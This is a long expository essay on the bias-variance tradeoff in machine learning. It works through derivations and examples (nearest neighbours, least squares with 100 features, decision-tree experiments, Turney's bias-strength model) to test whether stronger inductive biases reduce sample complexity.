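# The bias-variance tradeoff as an explanation of why stronger inductive biases reduce sample complexity

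## Inductive bias, sample complexity and the argument that connects them

Machine learning programs derive rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some need far more examples than others to learn the same task. The usual explanation comes from statistics and is called the bias-variance tradeoff. According to this explanation, a program with strong built-in assumptions learns nearly the same rule whichever examples it receives, so it needs only a few, but it makes systematic errors wherever those assumptions are wrong. Researchers disagree about whether this explanation also applies to large neural networks, which can have more adjustable parameters than training examples.

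### Learning from examples

Predicting the rent of a flat is an example of a learning problem. The input x is what a tenant can look up beforehand, such as the floor area and the age of the building, and the output y is the rent. The training set consists of N such pairs. A learning algorithm, or learner, uses the training set to produce a function f, which gives a prediction f(x) for any input x. We judge f on new flats, because a function that only memorized the training set could score perfectly on it. When y is a number, the task is called regression, and the usual measure of error is the squared error (y − f(x))², averaged over new cases.

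Two flats of the same size and age can have different rents, so no function of these inputs x can predict every rent y correctly. The best function predicts the average of y over all cases with the same x, as Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) prove in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. This average, written E[y|x], is called the regression function, and it is the "true function" that a learner tries to find. The error that remains even for this function is the noise, and its size depends on the task. If the task is to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, the input determines the output and the noise is zero. In identifying speech sounds, some recordings may be ambiguous. A learner can reduce only the error above the noise level, which is called excess error.

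### Why a learner needs an inductive bias

Tom Mitchell brought the word "bias" into machine learning in 1980. Dietterich and Kong, in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*, quote his definition: "any basis for choosing one generalization [hypothesis] over another, other than strict consistency" with the training data. This is now called inductive bias, which helps distinguish it from statistical bias, a different quantity discussed later.

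An inductive bias can be a hard constraint or a soft preference. A hard constraint limits the learner's hypothesis class, the set of functions it can output. For example, a learner that fits only straight lines can never output a curve. A soft preference ranks functions without ruling any out. For example, decision-tree programs, which classify a case by a series of yes-or-no questions, typically consider small trees before large ones and keep a small one if it fits. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) gives less obvious sources of inductive bias, including the wiring of a neural network and a penalty on large parameters.

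A learner with no inductive bias cannot predict the outcomes of cases it hasn't seen. Suppose three switches control a lamp through hidden wiring, and a learner has seen whether the lamp is on for five of the eight possible settings. The lamp could be on or off at each of the other three settings, and without an inductive bias the learner has no basis for predicting which.

| Switch A | Switch B | Switch C | Lamp |
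|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off |
| off | off | on | off |
| off | on | off | off |
| off | on | on | not seen |
| on | off | off | on |
| on | off | on | not seen |
| on | on | off | on |
| on | on | on | not seen |

There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill in the last column, and eight of them agree with the five observations. With all three switches on, four of these eight functions give a lit lamp and four give a dark one. The other two unseen settings split the same way. More data would not help much, because after seven settings had been observed, the two remaining functions would still give different results for the eighth.

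If the learner assumes that the lamp copies one of the switches, only three candidates remain. The single observation "A on, B and C off, lamp on" eliminates two of them, so the learner needs one example instead of eight. But if the lamp actually lights only when A and B are both on, a learner with this assumption will get at least two of the eight settings wrong whichever switch it chooses, however many examples it sees.

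Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general version by the same kind of counting. If there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen m inputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit the data, and at any unseen input they divide equally among the k outputs. Their example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, and the observations 4→4, 8→8 and 11→11. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives 0 for the input 0, but a certain cubic also passes through all three points and gives 9. The straight line comes from a class of only 361 functions, but this is no reason to favour it, because the cubics that share the other function's two leading terms form an equally small class. The two classes are equally strong constraints, and which one helps the learner depends entirely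 on the true function.

The no-free-lunch theorems extend this from one prediction to the comparison of whole learners. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, scored predictions as right or wrong on inputs outside the training set. He proved that for any two learners there are, loosely speaking, as many true functions on which the first does better as on which the second does. This holds even if one learner picks the candidate model that did best on held-out data and the other picks the one that did worst. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that experience with earlier tasks does not avoid this result, because predicting the next task from them is itself a learning problem to which the same count applies.

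The no-free-lunch theorem may matter less in practice. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, object that the theorem averages over all conceivable data sets, nearly all of them patternless, whereas real data sets are regular enough for a computer to compress them heavily. One general preference for simple functions may therefore work for a great many real tasks. The theorem also has an exception relevant to regression. In an earlier working paper, Wolpert noted that some learners do beat others on average under squared error. If an unseen output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, always predicting one half gives a squared error of 0.25, while always predicting 0 gives 0.5 on average. This advantage comes from hedging and involves no learning from the examples.

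### Counting the examples

Sample complexity is the amount of data a learner needs to reach a chosen level of performance. Formal definitions fix a tolerance, ε. *Automata Cascades* (2022), for instance, defines sample complexity as the size of the smallest sample that suffices to find a function within ε of the best one in the hypothesis class. This definition works well for a single class but is awkward for comparing learners with different assumptions, because a learner whose class contains only poor functions can get within ε of the best of them after a few examples.

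Sample complexity is the smallest number of training examples that brings a learner's expected error above the noise level, its excess error, below the tolerance. Suppose the noise in the rent example is 100, in squared units, and the tolerance is 10. The sample complexity is then the number of flats at which the learner's expected squared error first drops below 110. If the learner's assumptions alone cause a systematic error above the tolerance, its sample complexity is infinite. A ranking of learners by sample complexity can therefore reverse when the tolerance changes, which general statements about "data efficiency" tend to omit.

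*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) instead fixes the amount of data and measures how much inductive bias the learner needs to generalise.

### The argument

If we repeatedly collected fresh training sets of the same size N and ran the same learner on each, its predictions at any given input would vary around some average. The statistical bias is the gap between that average and the best possible prediction. The variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their average. Using these two terms, we can state the standard account as an argument with four premises.

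1. The expected squared error on a new case is the sum of the noise, the squared statistical bias and the variance.
2. A stronger inductive bias lowers the variance at every training-set size.
3. Variance is the part of the error that more data removes. A learner with less of it therefore needs less data.
4. The price is statistical bias, which is small when the built-in assumptions match the task.

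Therefore a learner with a strong, well-matched inductive bias reaches the tolerance with fewer examples.

Researchers usually state this argument in a sentence. Battaglia and colleagues write that inductive biases "often trade flexibility for improved sample complexity" and refer the reader to the bias-variance tradeoff to explain why. In *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019) call the tradeoff "a basic lesson of learning theory". They use it to explain why early systems that learned video games by trial and reward needed many orders of magnitude more practice than human experts. Those systems used generic neural networks, which have a weak inductive bias. They note twice that a strong bias helps only if it fits the data.

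They also gloss "greater variance" as the ability to master a wider range of patterns, whereas variance in premise 1 is how much the output changes when the training set changes. A learner that can represent many functions may well produce very different outputs from one training set to the next, but this claim about its behaviour needs a separate argument, which the compressed version omits.

### Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat

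The argument in this form goes back to a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues. Many researchers then hoped that neural networks trained on raw examples would spare them the tedious work of writing rules for vision and speech. Geman and colleagues replied that a network flexible enough to approximate almost any function shares a well-known weakness of all such methods, which is that they need very large training sets. These methods are consistent, meaning that their error falls to the noise level with unlimited data. With limited data, however, a machine versatile enough for a broad range of tasks is sensitive to the accidents of its particular training set. They wrote that "dedicated machines are harder to build but easier to train." Faster or parallel hardware would not help, because it would not supply more examples.

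Their test case was a machine that recognises every legible handwritten character, in any style, size, position or lighting. A human reader can label each one, so the noise is zero and a consistent learner would eventually stop making mistakes. They judged that a large enough training set exists only in theory, and concluded that a machine has practically no chance of mastering a complex task unless its builders put "carefully designed biases" into it beforehand. Such a bias is harmless only if the restricted class still contains the true function or something close to it. They thought that, in many cases, finding such a class amounts to solving the problem.

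Geman and colleagues supported this with an experiment on 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people, each a 16-by-16 grid of black and white pixels. Their classifier labelled a new digit according to the most similar digits in a training set of 200. One version measured similarity by the number of matching pixels. The other measured it by how little the first digit had to be deformed to match the second, so a digit and its shifted copy counted as identical. The deformation version made markedly fewer errors, while the pixel version only equalled a neural network. They credited the gain to better control of the variance. That is plausible, but their plot compares total error at a single training-set size, so it doesn't show the fall in variance or how many fewer examples the deformation version needed.

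The word "designed" has held up least well. Ebtekar and colleagues recount that in image recognition, neural networks with a few simple built-in regularities overtook systems built on hand-crafted features, and that networks with even less built-in structure have since largely replaced them. This history counts against the forecast that there would never be enough data, but not necessarily against the four premises, which allow plentiful data to substitute for assumptions.

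### Which premises are in doubt

For squared error, Premise 1 is algebra and nobody disputes it. The algebra doesn't carry over directly to zero-one loss, so Dietterich and Kong had to devise separate definitions of bias and variance for it.

The argument depends heavily on the proviso in premise 4. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) warns that some biases lower the variance but add more error than they remove, and without a reason to prefer one bias to another, the choice is a gamble. The premise also treats match as yes-or-no, but real assumptions are nearly always somewhat wrong, and how wrong they can be and still help depends on how much data there is.

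The usual reason for premise 3, given in lecture notes from the University of Washington, is that as N grows without limit, all data sets of size N start to look the same and the variance vanishes. But many learners become more flexible as they get more data. When Dietterich and Kong gave a decision-tree program more examples of an artificial six-class problem, it grew larger trees, and its statistical bias fell while its variance stayed large. The idea that data removes variance and assumptions determine statistical bias therefore holds best for a learner whose hypothesis class is fixed.

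Premise 2 is the weakest. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff: Textbooks Need an Update* (2019) collects versions of it from the standard literature. In Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook, for example, flexible models have low bias and high variance, and rigid models have the reverse. But the variance of neural networks can fall as they grow, and even Geman and colleagues saw it dip at their largest network sizes. Restricting the functions a learner can choose from also doesn't guarantee stability. If the few that remain are far apart, a small change in the data can move the learner from one to another.

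If premise 2 is false, the explanation fails, but the conclusion may still be true. Six years before Geman and colleagues, Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, related the strength of an inductive bias to the number of examples a learner needs. The proof is for classification and uses a technical measure of the hypothesis class's size, not variance.

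## The bias-variance decomposition as a count of training examples

Premise 1 of the standard argument is that the expected squared error on a new case is the sum of noise, squared statistical bias and variance. To turn this into a count of training examples, we also have to know how a particular learner's bias and variance change as its training set grows. We can work this out exactly for linear regression.

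### Deriving the decomposition

Let x be one input, for example a flat of 60 square metres built in 1970, and let g be the best possible prediction for it, E[y|x]. Let S be a training set of N flats, and let f(S) be the rent the learner predicts at x after training on S. Let f̄ be the average of f(S) over all training sets of size N.

Geman and colleagues reach the decomposition in two steps. The first separates out the noise. Write the error on a new flat as

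y − f(S) = (y − g) + (g − f(S))

and square it. This gives (y − g)², (g − f(S))² and a cross term, 2(y − g)(g − f(S)). Now average over all new flats with input x. The factor g − f(S) is the same for all of them, because the learner has already made its prediction, and y − g averages to zero, because g is by definition the average of y. The cross term therefore vanishes:

average of (y − f(S))² = noise + (f(S) − g)²

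This reasoning would fail for a flat in the training set, because f(S) would then depend on that flat's own rent.

The second step splits the excess error, (f(S) − g)², by putting f̄ between f(S) and g:

f(S) − g = (f(S) − f̄) + (f̄ − g)

Square this and average over training sets. The cross term is now 2(f(S) − f̄)(f̄ − g). The factor f̄ − g doesn't depend on the training set, and f(S) − f̄ is the deviation of a quantity from its own average, so it averages to zero. This leaves

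average excess error = average of (f(S) − f̄)² + (f̄ − g)² = variance + squared statistical bias

Suppose the best prediction is 500 and three equally likely training sets lead the learner to predict 498, 501 and 507. The average prediction is 502, so the statistical bias is 2 and its square is 4. The deviations from the average are −4, −1 and 5, so the variance is (16 + 1 + 25)/3 = 14. The squared errors are 4, 1 and 49, and their average is 18, the sum of the squared bias and the variance. The cross term vanishes because the deviations sum to zero. For most other measures of error, it need not vanish and the decomposition takes other forms.

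The average in the second step is over training sets of one fixed size N, so a learner's bias and variance depend on N. Their values at N = 100 do not determine their values at N = 1,000. The sample complexity for a tolerance ε is the smallest N at which squared bias plus variance, averaged over inputs, is at most ε. Finding it requires knowing how both terms change with N, which differs between learners.

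### Nearest neighbours at the two extremes

The k-nearest-neighbour method predicts the rent of a flat by averaging the rents of the k most similar flats in the training set. Geman and colleagues use this method to show bias and variance at their extremes.

When k = N, the method predicts the average rent of all the flats for every input. This average hardly changes from one training set to another, so the variance is close to zero. But if the expected rent of our flat is 30 below the average for the city, the squared bias is about 900, and more data will not reduce it.

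At k = 1 the method copies the rent of the most similar flat. With more data, that flat becomes more like the one in question, and the bias goes to zero. But the copied rent includes all of that flat's noise. In the rent example the noise is 100, so at every training-set size the excess error is at least 100 and the total error is at least 200. Premise 3, that more data removes variance, is therefore false in this case.

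Averaging over k neighbours divides the noise variance of the prediction by k. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* cites a textbook derivation of this 1/k rule for fixed training inputs and varying outputs. To reach a tolerance of 10 in the rent example, the learner has to average over more than ten flats, and the training set has to be large enough to contain that many similar flats. The sample complexity is infinite both at k = 1, because of variance, and at k = N, because of bias. Geman and colleagues note that the error falls to the noise level if k grows with N, but slowly enough for the k-th neighbour to keep getting closer.

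### One hundred features

Suppose an output y is a weighted sum of 100 features plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The features are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner uses least squares, which picks the 100 weights with the smallest sum of squared errors on N training examples. Because the true function is linear and the noise has mean 0, the fitted weights are correct on average. The statistical bias is therefore zero, and all of the excess error is variance.

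To find its size, consider the coefficient of feature 1. The training examples carry information about it only through the part of feature 1 that the other 99 features can't reproduce in the sample. The variance of the fitted coefficient is 1 divided by the sum of squares of this leftover part. That sum behaves like a sum of N − 99 squared standard Gaussian variables, because fitting the other 99 features uses up 99 examples. The reciprocal of a sum of m such squares has an average of 1/(m − 2), so each coefficient has a variance of 1/(N − 101). There are 100 coefficients, and their variances add up:

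excess error = 100/(N − 101)

With a tolerance of 0.1, the learner needs 1,101 examples. The usual rule of thumb, the number of coefficients divided by N, would give 1,000. The other 101 are needed because the features are accidentally correlated in a finite sample. With 100 or 101 examples, these correlations can be so strong that the expected error is infinite. With fewer examples than features, many fits are exact, and least squares needs another rule to choose among them.

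Guaranteeing a better result requires stronger assumptions. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) proves that when the true function is linear and its coefficients could be anything, no learner has a smaller worst-case excess error than least squares, whatever the distribution of the features. It also shows that Gaussian features are nearly the easiest case. With any other distribution, the worst-case excess error is at least 100/(N − 99), so at least 1,099 examples are necessary.

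Now suppose that only ten of the features affect the output, and that the learner knows which ten and fits only those. The same calculation gives an excess error of 10/(N − 11), so the learner needs 111 examples instead of 1,101. The constraint removes nine tenths of the variance and adds no bias, so the standard argument works here.

Real assumptions are rarely this accurate. Suppose the 90 omitted features do have a small effect, with a combined signal variance of 0.05, a twentieth of the noise. The learner can't represent this part of the function, so it has a squared bias of 0.05 at every training-set size. The omitted signal also disturbs the ten fitted coefficients, in the same way as additional noise would. The effective noise variance is 1.05, and

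excess error = 0.05 + 10.5/(N − 11)

This reaches 0.1 at 221 examples. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) prove the general formula for Gaussian features in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) shows that in very large problems the omitted signal adds to the noise in the same way for non-Gaussian features, provided they are independent and identically distributed.

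The table gives the number of examples at which each learner reaches various tolerances.

| Tolerance | All 100 features | The right 10 features | 10 features, signal of 0.05 omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 21 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 601 | 61 | 81 |
| 0.1 | 1,101 | 111 | 221 |
| 0.06 | 1,768 | 178 | 1,061 |
| 0.055 | 1,920 | 193 | 2,111 |
| 0.05 | 2,101 | 211 | never |
| 0.01 | 10,101 | 1,011 | never |

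When the constraint is exactly right, the restricted learner needs close to a tenth as many examples as the unrestricted one at every tolerance, which matches the ratio of their numbers of coefficients. When the constraint is slightly wrong, the reduction depends on the tolerance. At a tolerance of 1, the restricted learner needs only two additional examples because of the omitted signal. At 0.06 it still needs fewer examples than the unrestricted learner, but it has lost most of its advantage, and at 0.055 it needs more. At 0.05 and below, its sample complexity is infinite. The two learners have the same excess error, about 0.056, at exactly 1,901 examples, and beyond that the unrestricted learner is better. Sudjianto and Burakov give a formula for this crossover when the noise variance is 1. It occurs at d + 1 + (d − r)/B examples, where d is the number of features, r is the number the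 restricted learner keeps, and B is the variance of the omitted signal.

Choosing ten features is useful only if they are good ones. In Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), *Two models of double descent for weak features*, there are 100 features, 40 training examples, a total signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. The features' importance falls steeply from the first to the last. Suppose one learner keeps the ten most important features and another keeps ten at random. Both fit ten coefficients, so their constraints are equally strong. By the paper's formula, the first learner has a total error of about 0.12. The second has a total error of 1.26 on average, which is worse than the 1.04 it would get by ignoring the data and always predicting zero.

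The exact counts depend on the Gaussian assumption. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated least squares with five features from a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian. The excess error was 35% above the formula with 12 examples and 7% above it with 95. With features from a uniform distribution, which has no extreme values, the error was 10% below the formula with 12 examples and 2% below it with 95, so the formulas are least reliable for small samples.

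They also compared a more and a less restricted learner on real data, 64,000 complaints by credit-card customers to a US regulator. Both learners started from the same small language model and forecast whether the company would pay compensation. One kept the model's internal weights fixed and fitted only a final layer, while the other could also adjust the weights within narrow limits. On 10,000 later complaints, the adjustable learner's mean squared error was 0.0027 lower (95% interval 0.0011 to 0.0044). We would expect this beyond the crossover, but a comparison at one training-set size can't show where the crossover lies.

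### When the tradeoff cannot be avoided

The decomposition is an identity, and its derivation doesn't require the variance to rise when the bias falls. Going from 100 features to the right ten lowers the variance and leaves the bias at zero. Adding zero-mean random noise to a learner's predictions raises the variance and leaves the bias unchanged. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* points out that bias and variance would have to move in opposite directions if the total error stayed constant, but usually nothing keeps it constant.

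Geman and colleagues were inconsistent about whether the tradeoff always holds. They wrote that there is "often" a tradeoff, but also, without qualification, that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." They compared the tradeoff to an uncertainty principle, a phrase they took from the statistician Grenander. In physics, the uncertainty principle is a theorem that puts a lower limit on the product of two uncertainties. *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off* (Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) proves theorems of this kind for statistical estimation.

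Their main example is estimating the height of an unknown curve at one point between 0 and 1 from noisy observations. The learner knows only that the curve is smooth, for instance that its slope is bounded. An obvious method is to average the observations in a window of half-width h around the point. The bias is then at most a constant times h, because the curve can't change much within the window, and the variance is proportional to 1/(nh), where n measures the amount of data. A narrower window lowers the bias and raises the variance, and the product of the two is at most a constant divided by n, whatever the width.

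Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber prove that no other method can do fundamentally better. For curves with a bounded slope, the largest bias over all such curves, multiplied by the largest variance, is at least a constant divided by n. The theorem excludes methods with too much bias to be useful in practice. It also requires a sufficiently rich set of curves, because if all the curves lie close enough to zero, a method that always answers 0 has little bias and no variance.

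The proof compares two curves that differ only by a small bump at the point in question. Noisy data from the two curves look almost the same, but a method with a small bias must give different answers for them on average. Its answers must therefore change a lot in response to slight differences in the data, which makes its variance large.

Because of this bound, the smallest squared error a method can guarantee for curves with a bounded slope shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3). A method can achieve this rate only if its worst-case squared bias and worst-case variance shrink at the same rate. To reduce the error to a tenth, the learner needs about 32 times as much data. If it can also assume that the slope changes at a bounded rate, the error shrinks as n^(−4/5) and it needs about 18 times as much. Linear regression with a fixed number of features needs about 10 times as much. They prove a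 similar bound for the error over the whole curve.

Keeping the bias small raises the variance for typical curves too, not only for the worst ones. If a method's bias is as small as the best rate requires for every curve in the set, its variance is at least of order n^(−2/3) for all curves not close to the boundary of the set. A method therefore cannot gain much on a few favoured curves, for example by rounding small estimates to zero, while keeping its bias small everywhere.

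In other problems the tradeoff is weaker or absent. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber note that models with a fixed, finite number of parameters typically don't have one, because there is enough data for each parameter. The 100-feature regression is an example, since Mourtada's result implies that the learner with the best worst-case error there is unbiased.

The tradeoff is more complicated when most of the unknown quantities are zero. Suppose a learner has n noisy measurements of n quantities, at most s of which are nonzero, and s is much smaller than the square root of n. The best achievable worst-case error is of order s·log n. Every method that achieves it has a worst-case squared bias of that order, but its variance can be as low as order s, so bias and variance don't have to balance. A tradeoff still exists, because forcing the bias below a small fraction of this level raises the variance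 by a power of n. *Lower bounds for the trade-off between bias and mean absolute deviation* (2023), a follow-up paper, describes such problems as "driven by the worst-case bias". If the task is to estimate only the sum of the squares of the n quantities, and s is at least of the order of the square root of n, an unbiased method can achieve the best possible rate.

All these bounds concern the worst case over a set of possible truths. For any single truth, a learner can have both low bias and low variance if its assumptions happen to favour that truth. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber give the example of the James–Stein estimator, which estimates m unknown numbers by moving the observed averages towards a guess chosen in advance. With m = 100, noise of variance 1 and a tolerance of 0.1 on the total squared error, the plain averages need 1,000 observations of each number. The James–Stein estimator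 needs at most 20 if the guess is exactly right, and no more than 1,000 if it is wrong.

The bounds also don't support premise 2, that a stronger inductive bias lowers the variance. They relate a method's variance to its bias, not to how many functions it can represent or how many parameters it has. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber say that in models with more parameters than examples, the number of parameters no longer determines bias and variance in the familiar way.

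## How the match and strength of an inductive bias set statistical bias and variance

A learner's statistical bias and variance depend on the task and on the assumptions its designer chooses. The match of those assumptions is how well they agree with the true function, and their strength is how heavily the learner favours functions consistent with them. Premise 2 of the standard argument is that greater strength lowers variance, and premise 4 is that a good match keeps statistical bias small.

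### The two meanings of "bias"

Inductive bias is a property of the learner alone, so a program that fits straight lines has the same inductive bias whatever data it receives. Its statistical bias also depends on the true function and the size of the training set. The program has no statistical bias if the true function is a straight line, but Dietterich and Kong point out that if the function is a sine wave, the average fitted line misses every bump.

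*AI Biases as Asymmetries* describes both inductive and statistical bias as broken symmetries. An inductive bias is a learner's unequal treatment of candidate functions, while a statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between its predictions and the world. A system can have the first without the second. This matters for premise 4 because if the two were the same, adding an assumption would always add systematic error.

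### Six combinations of match and strength

In 1995, Dietterich and Kong described what to expect from each combination of match and strength. They call a hypothesis class appropriate if it contains a good approximation to the true function. Within the class, a preference is too strong if it leads the learner to pick worse functions over better ones, and too weak if it leaves the learner with too many candidates.

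| Hypothesis class | Preference within the class | Statistical bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| appropriate | too strong | high | low |
| appropriate | right | low | low |
| appropriate | too weak | low | high |
| inappropriate | too strong | high | low |
| inappropriate | right | high | moderate |
| inappropriate | too weak | high | high |

Only one row of the table has both low statistical bias and low variance, and it requires an appropriate class and a preference of the right strength. The first row shows that an appropriate class is not enough, because a learner that can represent the true function may still have high statistical bias if its preference for simpler functions is too strong. Variance mostly depends on the strength of the preference, as premise 2 requires, but at the right strength it is moderate for an inappropriate class and low for an appropriate one. Dietterich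 and Kong do not prove these entries, so the table lists informed expectations.

### Counting the errors of decision trees

They illustrated the table with classification tasks on a 15-by-15 square. Each point in the square belongs to a class, and the task is to learn the boundaries between classes from examples. They drew 200 training sets of 200 examples each, trained the learner once on each set, and tested all 200 resulting classifiers on a grid of 22,801 points. The main learner was C4.5, a decision-tree program that splits the square on one coordinate at a time, so all its boundaries are horizontal or vertical.

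In their separate definitions for classification, Dietterich and Kong count a test point as a bias error if more than half of the 200 trees misclassify it. The variance is the average number of errors per tree minus the number of bias errors. If 70% of the trees misclassify a point, it contributes 1 to the bias and −0.3 to the variance, because the other 30% classify it correctly. Instability therefore reduces the error at such points, whereas under squared error variance always adds to it.

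| Learner and task | Errors | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5, six classes with slanted boundaries | 2,834 | 1,788 | 1,046 |
| C4.5 with small trees only, same task | 4,476 | 4,281 | 195 |
| Nearest neighbour, same task | 2,074 | 377 | 1,697 |
| C4.5, boundaries parallel to the axes | 17 | 0 | 17 |

In the second row, every final region of a tree had to contain at least 25 training examples, which limits a tree to eight regions. This stronger assumption cut the variance by four fifths, as expected from premise 2. It also more than doubled the bias, because eight rectangles approximate six slanted regions poorly, and the total error rose by more than half. The nearest-neighbour method, here with a single neighbour, assumes little about the shape of the boundaries. It made the fewest errors of the three on this task, and variance accounted for four fifths of them.

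In the last row, the boundaries run parallel to the axes, so a tree can represent them exactly. C4.5 made 17 errors on average, none of them bias errors. As with the right ten features in the 100-feature regression, the well-matched assumption added no statistical bias. But the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the match, because the task is different and may be easier, and Dietterich and Kong do not report how nearest neighbour performed on it.

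A two-class task with a single diagonal boundary fits the table less well, because a mismatched inductive bias can show up mostly as variance. C4.5's trees can represent a diagonal only as a staircase, but only 177 of its 821 errors were due to statistical bias. Horizontal and vertical splits were equally likely, and over 200 training sets the staircases averaged out to something close to the diagonal. Statistical bias depends on the average of the learner's outputs, which need not belong to its hypothesis class.

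Strengthening a preference also doesn't always reduce the variance by much. Pruning removes branches that rest on little data, and textbooks recommend it for reducing variance. On the six-class task, it lowered the variance only from 1,046 to 1,015 and raised the bias from 1,788 to 1,927. Having 200 trees vote reduced the variance more. When each tree trained on a random resample of the examples, the variance fell to 581 and the bias rose to 2,067. When each tree instead chose its splits at random from the 20 best, the variance fell to 855 and the bias barely changed. Combining the resampling vote with a way of breaking the task into two-class questions lowered the bias to 1,562 and the variance to 845.

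Dietterich and Kong had no independent measure of strength. They measured bias and variance first, then used the table to infer whether the preference was too strong or too weak. Their experiment illustrates the table but can't test it, because a test has to set match and strength separately in advance.

### Setting strength and correctness separately

*How to Shift Bias* (Turney, 1996) models the strength and correctness of an inductive bias. There are 32 possible inputs, and each belongs to class 0 or class 1. The learner sees a label for every input, but noise flips each label with probability p. The learner also has a built-in guess for every input, which it gives as its answer with probability s. Otherwise it copies the label it saw. The probability s is the strength of the inductive bias, and the bias is correct for an input when the built-in guess matches the true class.

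If the built-in guess is right, the learner answers wrongly only when it copies a flipped label, which has probability (1 − s)p. If the built-in guess is wrong, the probability of a wrong answer is s + (1 − s)p. Turney measures error against the true class, not the noisy label. If q is the probability of a wrong answer in either case, the statistical bias has size q, the variance is q(1 − q), and the squared bias and variance add up to q. The table shows the values for p = 0.1.

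| Strength s | Right guess: squared bias | Right guess: variance | Wrong guess: squared bias | Wrong guess: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.106 | 0.219 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.048 | 0.303 | 0.248 |
| 0.75 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.601 | 0.174 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the guess is right, greater strength lowers both the squared bias and the variance to zero, so there is no tradeoff. When the guess is wrong, the statistical bias rises steadily with strength, but the variance rises and then falls. The variance is largest at a strength of about 0.44 and stays above its value at zero strength until the strength reaches about 0.89. Turney puts this peak at 0.5, which is exact only when there is no label noise. The variance is high in the middle because the learner sometimes follows the data and sometimes follows a guess that contradicts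 them. Premise 2 is therefore false for this learner whenever its guess is wrong and only moderately strong.

The result depends on the learner choosing either its built-in guess or the label. If it instead averaged the two, with weight s on the guess and 1 − s on the label, its statistical bias would be the same, but its variance would be (1 − s)²p(1 − p), which falls as s rises whether the guess is right or wrong. At s = 0.5 the variance would be 0.0225 instead of 0.2475. Premise 2 therefore holds for learners that blend their assumptions with the data, but it can fail for learners that choose between them.

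Turney used the model to study how strong an assumption should be when no one yet knows whether it is right. In the simulations, a population of 1,000 learners evolved over 10,000 generations. A learner scored only if it answered all 32 test questions correctly, and Turney scaled the score so that a learner relying entirely on correct guesses would average 1. With 1% label noise, learners that only copied labels would average 0.73.

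When Turney fixed the strength at 0.75, the population's average score took 6,443 generations to pass 0.5, because strong wrong guesses kept almost every learner from scoring, and it finished at 0.91. At a fixed strength of 0.25, the average passed 0.5 in 24 generations but finished at only 0.77. When Turney raised the strength gradually from 0 to 1 over the first 5,000 generations, the average was above 0.5 from the start and finished at 0.98. These figures come from single runs that Turney describes as typical. They suggest that a learner should rely more on its assumptions as evidence for them accumulates, which requires a way to find out how good they are.

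### A guess that counts as k observations

For the blending learner, we can calculate exactly how many training examples an assumption is worth. Turney mentions a natural way to measure the strength of a preference, by the number of training examples needed to overcome it.

Suppose we want to find the weight of an object. We have n readings from a scale, each with noise of variance 1, and a guess from a catalogue that is wrong by an unknown amount D. The average of the readings is unbiased and has variance 1/n. Alternatively, we can treat the guess as if it were k additional readings:

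estimate = (sum of the readings + k × guess)/(n + k)

The guess makes up a fraction k/(n + k) of the estimate, so the statistical bias has size kD/(n + k). The n readings contribute a total variance of n, and dividing by n + k divides the variance by (n + k)². Adding the squared bias and the variance gives

excess error = (k²D² + n)/(n + k)²

Here k is the strength of the inductive bias, and D measures its match, with smaller values meaning a better match. Raising k always lowers the variance. To find the best k, differentiate the error with respect to k. The derivative has the same sign as kD² − 1, so the error falls until k = 1/D² and rises after that. The best strength does not depend on n. At this strength k²D² equals k, and the formula simplifies to

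excess error = 1/(n + k)

This is the error of an average of n + k readings, so a guess used at its best strength is worth exactly 1/D² readings, however many real ones there are. It is worth 4 readings when D = 0.5 and 100 when D = 0.1. Halving the guess's error quadruples the number of readings it is worth.

These figures assume that we know how good the guess is. Suppose we think that D is 0.1 and set k = 100, but D is really 0.5. At n = 4 the error is 0.232, slightly below the 0.25 from the readings alone. At n = 5 it is 0.227, above the 0.2 from the readings alone, and from then on the guess increases the error. Comparing the formula with 1/n, the error from the readings alone, shows that the guess helps at every n if k is at most 2/D², twice its best value. If k is larger, the guess helps only while n is below k/(kD² − 2).

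The next table gives the number of readings needed to reach various tolerances.

| Tolerance | Readings alone | D = 0.5, k = 4 | D = 0.5, k = 100 | D = 0.1, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 16 | 130 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 196 | 700 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 996 | 2,028 | 900 |

The overconfident learner in the fourth column eventually reaches the target error, but it needs up to 2,300 more readings than a learner that uses no guess. Its squared bias is k²D²/(n + k)², which shrinks as the n real readings outnumber the k imaginary ones. A hard constraint corresponds to an infinite k, so the learner ignores the readings and its error stays at D².

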